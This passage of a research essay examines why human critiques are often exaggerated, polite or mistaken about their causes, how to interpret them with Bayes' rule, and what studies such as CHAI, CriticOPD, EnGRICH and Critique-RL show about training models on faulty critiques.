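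Language models from 2024 were poor at interpreting exaggerated prices. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) repeated the price experiments with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' estimates of what things cost correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. Yet the models tended to take exaggerated prices literally, and their interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. They also failed to infer attitudes from exaggeration as people do, and Claude inferred more annoyance from literal statements than from exaggerated ones. Showing the models one worked example of the reasoning in Kao's model raised the correlation for interpretations to about 0.6 for GPT and Gemini but barely changed it for Claude. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only normal prices, helped about as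 much. Current models may well do better, but the result shows that a listener can have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

Even when an exaggeration is interpreted correctly, it reveals mainly the critic's overall judgment. A complaint that a text took "a million years" to read doesn't show whether it was too long or too difficult. How strong a judgment the words imply also depends on the speaker. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, which uses a false statement to make the truth clearer, from words like "amazingly" that only add emphasis and needn't reflect the truth. If an editor calls every draft "unreadable", the word conveys little about any particular draft.

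### Mistaken reasons

Critics can also be sincere, literal and wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence for this, including some from shops. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly. In another test, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured items towards the right.

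Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary criticism. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and intolerant in the other. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Those who saw the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the traits seem irritating. They were reacting to a real fault, his coldness and intolerance, but a teacher who accepted their explanation and worked on his accent would not have corrected it.

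Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked to explain a reaction judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than remembering how they decided. This often gives the right answer because plausible causes are often the real ones, but it fails when the real cause is something people wouldn't think of, such as the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a factor that shifted the choice may still not have been the most important one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision and not part of the process of deciding, so failing to report it was not a failure of introspection. This objection may defend introspection, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on a critique, because they need to know a problem's cause to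 fix it.

Those studies reveal wrong reasons only by comparing groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individuals giving wrong reasons, which Wu later used with AI answers. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including suspicions reported afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants were no better at noticing swaps when the two faces were less alike.

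Some of the reasons people gave for swapped choices must have been invented. A person who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons described the face originally chosen, such as praise for the smile of a woman who, after the swap, wasn't smiling. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices, so a listener can't identify invented reasons by how confident the critic sounds.

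The effect also appears in experiments that don't use photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises later experiments in which many participants still missed the swap after researchers had accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure. None of these experiments shows how often people's reasons for their real choices are wrong.

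Asking for reasons may also change the judgment. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had also ranked. Before rating them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. A second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, again found less agreement with expert opinion after introspection.

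The MIT Press Reader gives several reasons for caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five is too few to settle anything. Students may have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just written. Experts are also a doubtful standard for learning what a particular student likes. A student who decides on reflection that she prefers a jam the experts despise may have found out what she wants.

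Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes changed by reflection might be better informed, but argue that the change can have negative consequences. One condition for the change is that a reason conflicting with the original feeling is easy to think of. A simple precaution is to record the verdict before asking for reasons, so that the reasons can't alter it.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to this pessimism about self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers separately estimated the weights from the choices, much as a reward learner would. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and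 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists who heard about the homes experiment had predicted 0.44. Many participants used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the three figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, such as considering only the most important attribute, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

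This conflicts with the older studies less than it seems to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. Morris and colleagues displayed every attribute by name and told participants to pay attention to how they chose, so the real causes met both conditions. Someone comparing flights on a booking screen is in a similar position, and an assistant should generally believe what she says about price and stops. A reader who reacts badly to a page of prose has no such list, and her reason may be one she would never think to mention.

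### Missing vocabulary and politeness

A critic may notice a problem without having the word for it. An experienced editor would say that the sales sentence omits a step, but a reader without that vocabulary may call it "factually wrong" because that is the nearest complaint they know how to make. Similarly, the jam tasters were students, who can taste distinctions that only trained tasters can name. It helps to have critics mark where the problem is, because they can point to a sentence without knowing what to call its flaw.

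Politeness, unlike exaggeration, makes a problem sound smaller or replaces it with another. "Maybe add an example?" may be a tactful way to say "I didn't understand any of this." Adding an example would then be harmless but inadequate, and the critic's overall judgment is missing. A polite critic may also mention a minor fault, such as a misplaced comma, instead of a serious one that would hurt to hear.

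Wu and Schunn used comments and revisions from 185 American high-school students to study how such softening affects people who receive criticism. Praise that cushioned a criticism predicted whether the writer agreed that there was a problem. Hedges predicted whether the writer acted on the comment, apart from any effect on understanding or agreement. Critics therefore have reason to choose words for their effect on the writer as well as for accuracy. People criticising a machine have less need for tact, but may still soften their comments out of habit.

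### What a false complaint is still worth

Bayes' rule can separate how useful a complaint is from whether it is literally true. Suppose a reader calls a paragraph "factually wrong" and the listener considers three possibilities, treating them as mutually exclusive for simplicity. The listener then runs a fact check that misses 10% of errors and never flags a correct claim. The check finds no errors.

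| State of the paragraph | Probability beforehand | Chance of this complaint | After the complaint | After the fact check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 10% | 60% | 45% | 8% |
| Unclear writing | 30% | 20% | 45% | 77% |
| No problem | 60% | 2% | 9% | 15% |

Multiplying the three starting probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.02 to account for the complaint gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.012. Dividing each by their total, 0.132, gives the fourth column. The fact check cuts the weight on factual error to a tenth of its previous value, so the weights become 0.006, 0.06 and 0.012. Dividing these by their total, 0.078, gives the last column.

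The complaint is now probably false, but there is an 85% chance that the paragraph has a real problem, up from 40% before the reader commented. A system that deletes the complaint because the fact check contradicted it, but keeps the result of the check, would put that chance at 34%. It would probably leave the paragraph alone, even though the evidence favours rewriting it for clarity.

This conclusion depends mostly on the reader being ten times as likely to say "factually wrong" about an unclear paragraph (20%) as about a good one (2%). If the reader made the complaint about 20% of good paragraphs too, the probability of a real problem after the fact check would be only 35%, barely more than without the complaint. The listener should estimate these rates from the reader's record, for example by also giving the reader some paragraphs that others have already found clear and accurate, rather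 than assume that every complaint points to a real problem.

The same method leads to a different conclusion about the remedy. The reader's request for 20% is good evidence that the sales sentence confuses people, but not that 20% is correct. The assistant could keep the figure and add that the second fall was 10% of an already smaller amount.

### Readings that no complaint could contradict

An assistant that reinterprets inaccurate complaints can make any complaint fit what it already assumes. Suppose it assumes that the user's real problem with every draft is repetition. It takes "too long" to mean repetitive, "factually wrong" to mean that the reader lost track among the repetitions, and "too short" to mean that repetition crowded out the substance. Each complaint then appears to confirm the assumption, and the user has no way to tell the assistant that it is mistaken. If the assistant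 took complaints literally, they could at least count as evidence against its assumption.

Evidence on introspection partly supports this objection. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights behind them. The participants' own reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the estimated weights as these observers' guesses did. A listener who overrules a person's stated reasons may well replace a good report with a worse guess. Outsiders can also share the critic's mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who only read a description of an experiment tended to predict the same wrong reasons that its participants gave. A language model trained on what people write could easily have absorbed the same plausible theories.

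Part of the reply is to choose the candidate problems, and estimate how likely each is to produce each complaint, before reading the critique. Under each candidate, the probabilities of everything a reader might say, including nothing, must add up to 100%. A theory that makes one remark more likely must therefore make another less likely, so an assistant that becomes more confident in a theory whatever the reader says has miscalculated. In the earlier example, the complaint alone raised the probability of a real problem from 40% to 91%. Without the complaint, the probability would have fallen to 32%. The complaint had a 13.2% chance of occurring, and the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is exactly 40%.

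The listener can also test its interpretation by making rival revisions and showing them to the critic. An experiment shows why this is better than asking the critic to explain their reaction. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. There were four versions, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib and with or without a physical description of the baby. Of the students who read the crib description, 86% said it increased the emotional impact, but ratings of impact with and without it differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Students who hadn't read the description predicted that it would have increased the impact, so even unanimous agreement among readers wouldn't have shown that it did.

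For the sales report, the assistant could prepare one version that explains the calculation and another that only rewords the sentence, and keep the original for comparison. The reworded version is a control, since a critic may approve of any change made in response to a complaint. The critic should see the versions in random order, without labels saying what each was meant to fix, and judge each one before giving any reasons. Johansson's participants defended photographs they had rejected, so a label such as "the clearer version you asked for" could produce agreement by itself. The test measures which version helps the reader, not whether the arithmetic is right, so 20% is still wrong even if the critic prefers a version that includes it.

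The result has to be able to count against the listener's theory. Suppose the assistant takes the paragraph that passed its fact check and rewrites it for clarity. Suppose also that the critic would still object 20% of the time if the problem was unclear writing, 90% if it was a factual error, and 50% if there was no problem.

| State of the original paragraph | Before the test | If the critic accepts the rewrite | If the critic still objects |
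| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 8% | 1% | 23% |
| Unclear writing | 77% | 88% | 51% |
| No problem | 15% | 11% | 26% |

When a critic objects, unclear writing is still the most likely cause, but the facts are worth checking again. Repeated tests on the same critic become less informative, because someone who has read the explanation once will understand the original too. New readers avoid this problem and work well for testing clarity, but they are less useful when the assistant wants to know what a particular user likes.

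Finally, the listener has to allow for the possibility that nothing is wrong. If the table of possibilities had left out "no problem", the complaint and the fact check would have made unclear writing 91% probable and a real problem certain, no matter how often this reader complained about good paragraphs. Asking about a suspected fault can also create a complaint. Nisbett and Wilson showed some students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, then apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings. The noise had no detectable effect, but 55% of these students said it had lowered at least one rating. An assistant that asks "Was the second paragraph unclear?" may get the same kind of answer, so it should first ask whether anything needs changing, and accept "no".

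## What faulty critiques do to a trained model

An assistant revising one report can show the critic different versions and find out that it misread the complaint, but a developer who trains a model on thousands of critiques usually can't go back to the people who wrote them. People often notice a real problem but misdiagnose it, so some of the training data will be wrong in its details even if every critic is sincere.

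### Three routes from a critique to training

The reader who called the correct total of 19% "factually wrong" and asked for 20% could affect a model in several ways, most directly if developers have a model revise the report to follow the critique, then train on the revision. If the reviser obeys the reader, the training data will contain a report with 20% as the version to imitate, and perhaps the original as the version to avoid. The finished data won't include the mistaken critique, only the two reports and which one is supposedly better. A filter can catch some of these errors, and Jin and colleagues found one essential when they trained on rewrites of criticised chat answers.

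A reward model can also be trained to write a critique before it chooses between outputs. People's critiques then serve as examples to copy or as a standard for grading the model's critiques. If the grading relies on a misreading of a person's critique, the model could score well for calling unclear sentences "factually wrong", and it would then apply the same mistaken criterion to every output it judged.

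The critique can also serve as extra context for a teacher, a stronger model whose probabilities guide a student's training. The student writes an answer, the teacher uses the critique to assign a probability to each word, and the student learns from those probabilities without seeing the critique. If the teacher interprets the critique literally, it gives "20%" a higher probability as the next word, and the student learns to write it.

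### Corrupted critiques of video captions

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effects of faulty critiques in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. In their system, CHAI, a model drafts a caption for a short video, and a trained annotator writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the caption, and the annotator edits the critique until the revision is accurate. For example, one draft described a surfer who starts out kneeling and has a red patch on his shorts. The critique pointed out that he starts in a crouch and that there is no patch. A second annotator checks each critique and caption, and both annotators can earn bonuses for accuracy.

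This produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and final caption. The researchers kept 5,000 for testing and used the rest to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write captions, critique them, revise them and judge whether they were accurate. The model's probability of answering "yes" when asked if a caption was accurate served as its reward score. The researchers then had language models introduce one type of flaw at a time into the critiques, and repeated the training.

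| Critiques used in training | Reward accuracy | Caption score | Critique score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, checked | 89.8% | 18.2 | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 73.1% | 14.8 | 35.7 |
| Human, remedy removed | 67.2% | 13.4 | 32.9 |
| Human, one correction omitted | 56.6% | 12.5 | 28.7 |
| Human, false content added or substituted | 47.1% | 12.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 62.0% | 12.7 | 26.2 |
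| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 44.5% | 10.9 | 21.1 |

Reward accuracy is how often the model scores the final caption higher than the draft, so guessing would give 50%. The other two scores measure how many short word sequences the model's text shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

A model trained only on captions had a caption score of 12.0. Adding yes-or-no judgements and checked critiques raised the score to 18.2, but with false critiques it was 12.1, so almost all of the benefit disappeared. Removing the remedies from critiques, for example by cutting "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is not wearing white", also removed more than three quarters of the benefit. Cen and colleagues estimate that critiques without remedies, such as one that reads only "The answer is incorrect", make up 47% to 49% of the critiques in two sets of text tasks published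 by OpenAI, and 90% in a set about videos.

The table seems to show that false content does the most harm, followed by omissions and then missing remedies, but the damaged critiques don't separate these errors cleanly. The researchers made the false critiques with two prompts. One replaced a correct detail with a wrong one, as in "the man is wearing blue, not white", and told the model to keep phrases such as "not white" because they mark real errors in the draft. The resulting critique still gives the right verdict and finds the right fault, but its remedy is mainly what is wrong. The other prompt inserted a false complaint, sometimes about a caption that had no faults, which makes the verdict wrong as well. The paper reports a single result, 47.1%, for the mixture, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from wrong details about real faults and how much from wrong verdicts.

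The other two conditions also contain wrong verdicts. If a critique made only one point, the prompt for omitting a correction replaced it with a statement that the caption was accurate. The prompt for removing remedies did the same to critiques that contained only suggestions.

It is also unclear from the paper's Appendix E whether the researchers produced new final captions from the altered critiques, since the prompts there change only the critiques. This affects how to interpret the fall in reward accuracy, because the yes-or-no labels came from people's ratings of the captions, not from the critiques. If the captions and labels stayed the same, the false critiques lowered reward accuracy by 43 points even though the training examples for that task were correct. If the researchers regenerated the captions, some of the captions labelled accurate contained new errors, and the fall is less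 surprising.

Cen and colleagues didn't test training sets in which only some critiques were faulty. Their closest comparison is between checked and unchecked human critiques, which reflects mistakes that annotators really made. Reward accuracy was 16.7 points lower with unchecked critiques, but the second annotators corrected captions as well as critiques, so this gap also combines two effects.

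False critiques can be useful if the training data label them as false. The CHAI model's normal training included some of the same artificial errors as examples of critiques to reject.

The trained model's own critiques could also mislead it. Its reward accuracy averaged 89.8% across the five types of caption when it judged them directly, 79.6% when it wrote a critique first, and 90.6% when it wrote the critique after judging. It therefore seems wise to get the verdict before the critique from models as well as from people.

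### Whether models use the content of a critique

A critique could help in training just by signalling that an answer needs work. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested whether the critique's content matters. In their method, first published in 2025, a small student model attempts a problem, and a larger teacher criticises the attempt and writes a better answer. The student then trains to produce the better answer from the problem, its own attempt and the critique. After training, it receives only the problem.

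The experiment used about 10,000 problems and kept the students' attempts and the better answers fixed. Some students trained with the critique of their own attempt, some with a real critique of an unrelated problem, and some with the same generic sentence every time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests, averaged over three training runs.

| Critique in training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
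| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Only the critiques differed, so the student must have been using their content. Training on irrelevant critiques also gave worse results than training on a sentence with no information, most clearly on AMC 2023. The AIME differences are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, and the gap between relevant and generic critiques is little more than one problem.

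An irrelevant critique is about another problem altogether, whereas a misdiagnosis, such as calling an unclear paragraph "factually wrong", is at least about the right paragraph. The experiment also kept the target answers correct, which protected the student from the most obvious danger. In normal use, the teacher writes the better answer after reading the critique, so a false critique could damage the target too.

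Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that the student learns to judge whether a critique is valid, since it did best when half of its original attempts were correct. But that test varied the share of correct attempts and didn't include false critiques. In a few case studies, the trained model ignored nonsensical critiques, though critiques with plausible mistakes would be a harder test.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the critique to the teacher as context. The paper addresses a weakness in ordinary distillation, where the teacher rates each token (a word or part of a word) in a solution that the student wrote. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher tends to follow it. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, its chance of correctly completing the student's wrong solutions fell from 82% when it took over at the start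 to 29% when it took over near the end. But when the researchers asked it to point out errors, 73% to 81% of those it named were real, as judged by another model that had the correct answers.

The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher lists the errors in a wrong solution, and the student rewrites everything after the last one with the critique in view. Each token of the rewrite then receives the score

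score = ln P_teacher(token | text, critique) − ln P_student(token | text)

A positive score for a token makes the student more likely to write it in future. Suppose the student gives the right next token a probability of 20%. The teacher gives it 10% because of the earlier mistake, but 60% after reading the critique. Without the critique, the score is ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, and training makes the right token less likely. With the critique, the score is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If a false critique raised the teacher's probability of a wrong token in the same way, training would reinforce that token just as strongly.

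The researchers varied the feedback while training a 1.7-billion-parameter student, then averaged its results over six mathematics tests.

| Feedback | Average score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critique and correct final answer | 54.57 | – |
| Critique only | 53.72 | −0.85 |
| Generic message | 53.11 | −1.46 |
| Correct final answer only | 48.67 | −5.90 |
| Ordinary distillation, no rewriting | 50.18 | −4.39 |

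The generic message was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." It keeps the verdict that the solution is wrong but omits what the errors are and how to fix them. Some information about where the errors are also remains, because every version with rewriting used the teacher's list of errors to decide where the rewrite should begin. The verdict and location together were enough to produce two thirds of the improvement over ordinary distillation.

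These results come from single training runs, so differences of about half a point could be due to chance. The critique on its own beat the generic message by only 0.61 points. Over three runs, however, replacing the critique and answer with the generic message lowered the score by 1.78 points, so the content did help. It helped only when the student was allowed to write long solutions. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on generic messages did slightly better.

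The loss of 5.90 points includes both the value of the critique and the harm from training with only the final answer. Students trained that way did worse than students who had no feedback, probably because they learned to state an answer without deriving it. A vague complaint worked much better here than a correct remedy with no diagnosis.

CriticOPD also avoids nearly all wrong verdicts because it sends the critic only solutions whose final answer is wrong or missing. With this filter, it improved the average from 50.08 to 54.65 over three runs, even though the critic probably listed some false errors. Essays and reports have no answer key, so a developer who works with them lacks this protection.

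### Reward models that learn from people's critiques

A reward model that chooses between two answers can choose correctly for bad reasons, and ordinary training still rewards it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's critiques to reward good reasons as well. Only 12,000 of its 60,000 comparisons come with a human critique.

A language model first turns each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should make. A second model learns to write such lists for new comparisons, including the 48,000 that have no critique. A third checks the reward model's own critique against the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

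q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has four points, and the critique matches two, omits one and gets one wrong. Its score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. Omitting the last point instead would have raised the score to 0.67, so the formula penalises false statements more than omissions. The reward model earns credit for its critique only when it also chooses the right answer. If all its attempts at a comparison fail, it tries again with the list and the labels, but isn't told which answer people preferred.

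The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of reward models, for two starting models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Human critiques were more useful as a source of key points than as text to copy, and imitating them made the smaller model worse. Rewarding key points improved the model's reasons as well as its choices. When Li and colleagues removed that reward, the share of the larger model's correct choices that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%. Training a language model against the reward model that had learned from key points raised its instruction-following score from 84.8% to 87.1%. Using a reward model that had learned from choices alone lowered the score to 83.7%.

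None of this tests what happens when the human critiques are wrong. If a critic calls an unclear paragraph "factually wrong", the list will include a factual error, and a reward model that correctly identifies the lack of clarity will lose credit. The second model may then extend the mistake to comparisons that no person criticised. Its training partly guards against this by favouring lists that rank critiques with correct choices above those with wrong ones. That should weed out criteria unrelated to what people prefer, but a criterion like "too long" could survive because long drafts are often repetitive.

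The main measures of critique quality wouldn't detect such an error, because they compare the reward model's reasons with people's reasons. In a more independent check, other models revised answers using the critiques. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than the competing methods' critiques did, including on mathematics and programming tasks where the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

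### Critiques that spoil correct answers

A false verdict can do harm even when the reviser is competent, because it prompts a change to something that was right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Critique-RL*, using pairs of models in which a critic comments on an answer and an actor revises it. They counted how often wrong answers became right and how often right answers became wrong.

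The critic was first trained with rewards based on the actor's answers, and its behavior depended on how those rewards were set. Rewarding correct final answers made the critic too cautious, and the actor left many wrong answers unchanged. When a corrected answer received 1 point and a correct answer that stayed correct received only 0.2, the critic pushed for changes, and the actor turned more right answers into wrong ones.

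Suppose that 80% of the original answers are right and that, when the critic objects, the actor fixes 40% of the wrong answers but spoils 30% of the right ones.

| Critic's behaviour | Final accuracy | Average reward with the 1 and 0.2 scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never objects | 80% | 0.16 |
| Always objects | 64% | 0.19 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 88% | 0.24 |

Both rewards are highest for a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. A critic that can't has to treat all answers alike, and the choice of reward determines whether it objects to every answer or to none.

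Critics trained only on example critiques raised the actor's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, they lowered it from 50.0% to 46.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 63.4% to 59.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Their verdicts on AQuA were right only 62% and 69% of the time.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded only correct verdicts, and the second also rewarded critiques that led to correct revisions. The trained critics raised accuracy on AQuA by 6.7 and 2.4 points. Removing the protection for verdicts from the second stage reduced the smaller model's gain by 3.2 points. All the critics also did better when a perfect checker supplied the verdict, which confirms that false verdicts were part of the problem.

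The actor in these experiments didn't learn from its revisions, so each spoiled answer affected only one problem. A developer who trained a model on the revisions would be training it to imitate the spoiled answers too. In mathematics, the developer could filter them out with an answer key, but for most writing they would need another fallible judge.

### Varying the verdict, diagnosis and remedy separately

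No study described here varied the parts of a critique one at a time. An experiment that did so would start with some sound outputs and some whose faults experts had already established. The sales report can illustrate what the critiques might look like. Its real fault is that it doesn't explain why two falls of 10% make a total fall of 19%.

| Sentence | Critique | Error in the critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
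| Unclear | "This skips a step. Explain that the second fall is from a lower base." | None |
| Unclear | "The total is wrong. Explain that the second fall is from a lower base." | Diagnosis |
| Unclear | "This skips a step. Change the total to 20%." | Remedy |
| Unclear | "The total is wrong. Change it to 20%." | Diagnosis and remedy |
| Unclear | "This is fine." | Verdict |
| Already explained | "This is fine." | None |
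| Already explained | "The total is wrong. Change it to 20%." | Verdict, and so everything else |

The critiques of each sentence should be similar in length and tone, or the model might react to those differences instead of the errors. The errors should also be ones people make, such as regularly confusing unclear writing with factual error, rather than random substitutions like "blue" for "black".

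Experiments should test each kind of error at several rates, such as 10%, 30% and 100% of the critiques, because developers need to know what happens at the lower rates and CHAI tested only the extremes. At each rate, one model should train on revisions that stay correct even when the critique is faulty, and another on revisions that follow the faulty critique. Comparing the two models would show how much of the harm comes from the critique's text and how much from the damaged revisions, which the CHAI results don't establish.

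The experiment should also compare a literal reviser with a careful one that checks the figure, keeps it and looks for another reason the reader objected. If the careful reviser's model did nearly as well as one trained on correct critiques, false diagnoses would matter much less than the CHAI figures suggest. The baselines would be training with no critiques and training with only "something is wrong here".

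A model that has learned to confuse clarity with factual accuracy could still get a good overall score on a mixture of pairs, so the researchers should test it separately on pairs that differ only in clarity and pairs that differ only in factual accuracy. They should also count repaired and spoiled outputs separately, as Xi and colleagues did, and repeat every run, because some effects in CriticOPD were barely larger than chance.

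Five kinds of faulty critique, three rates, two kinds of revision and three repetitions make 90 training runs, plus the baselines. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues needed about 8 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples. If each run took that long, the 90 runs would take about 720 GPU-hours, not counting the work of writing the critiques and revisions. Comparing literal with careful revisers would require more runs, but only for the condition in which the revisions follow the critiques.
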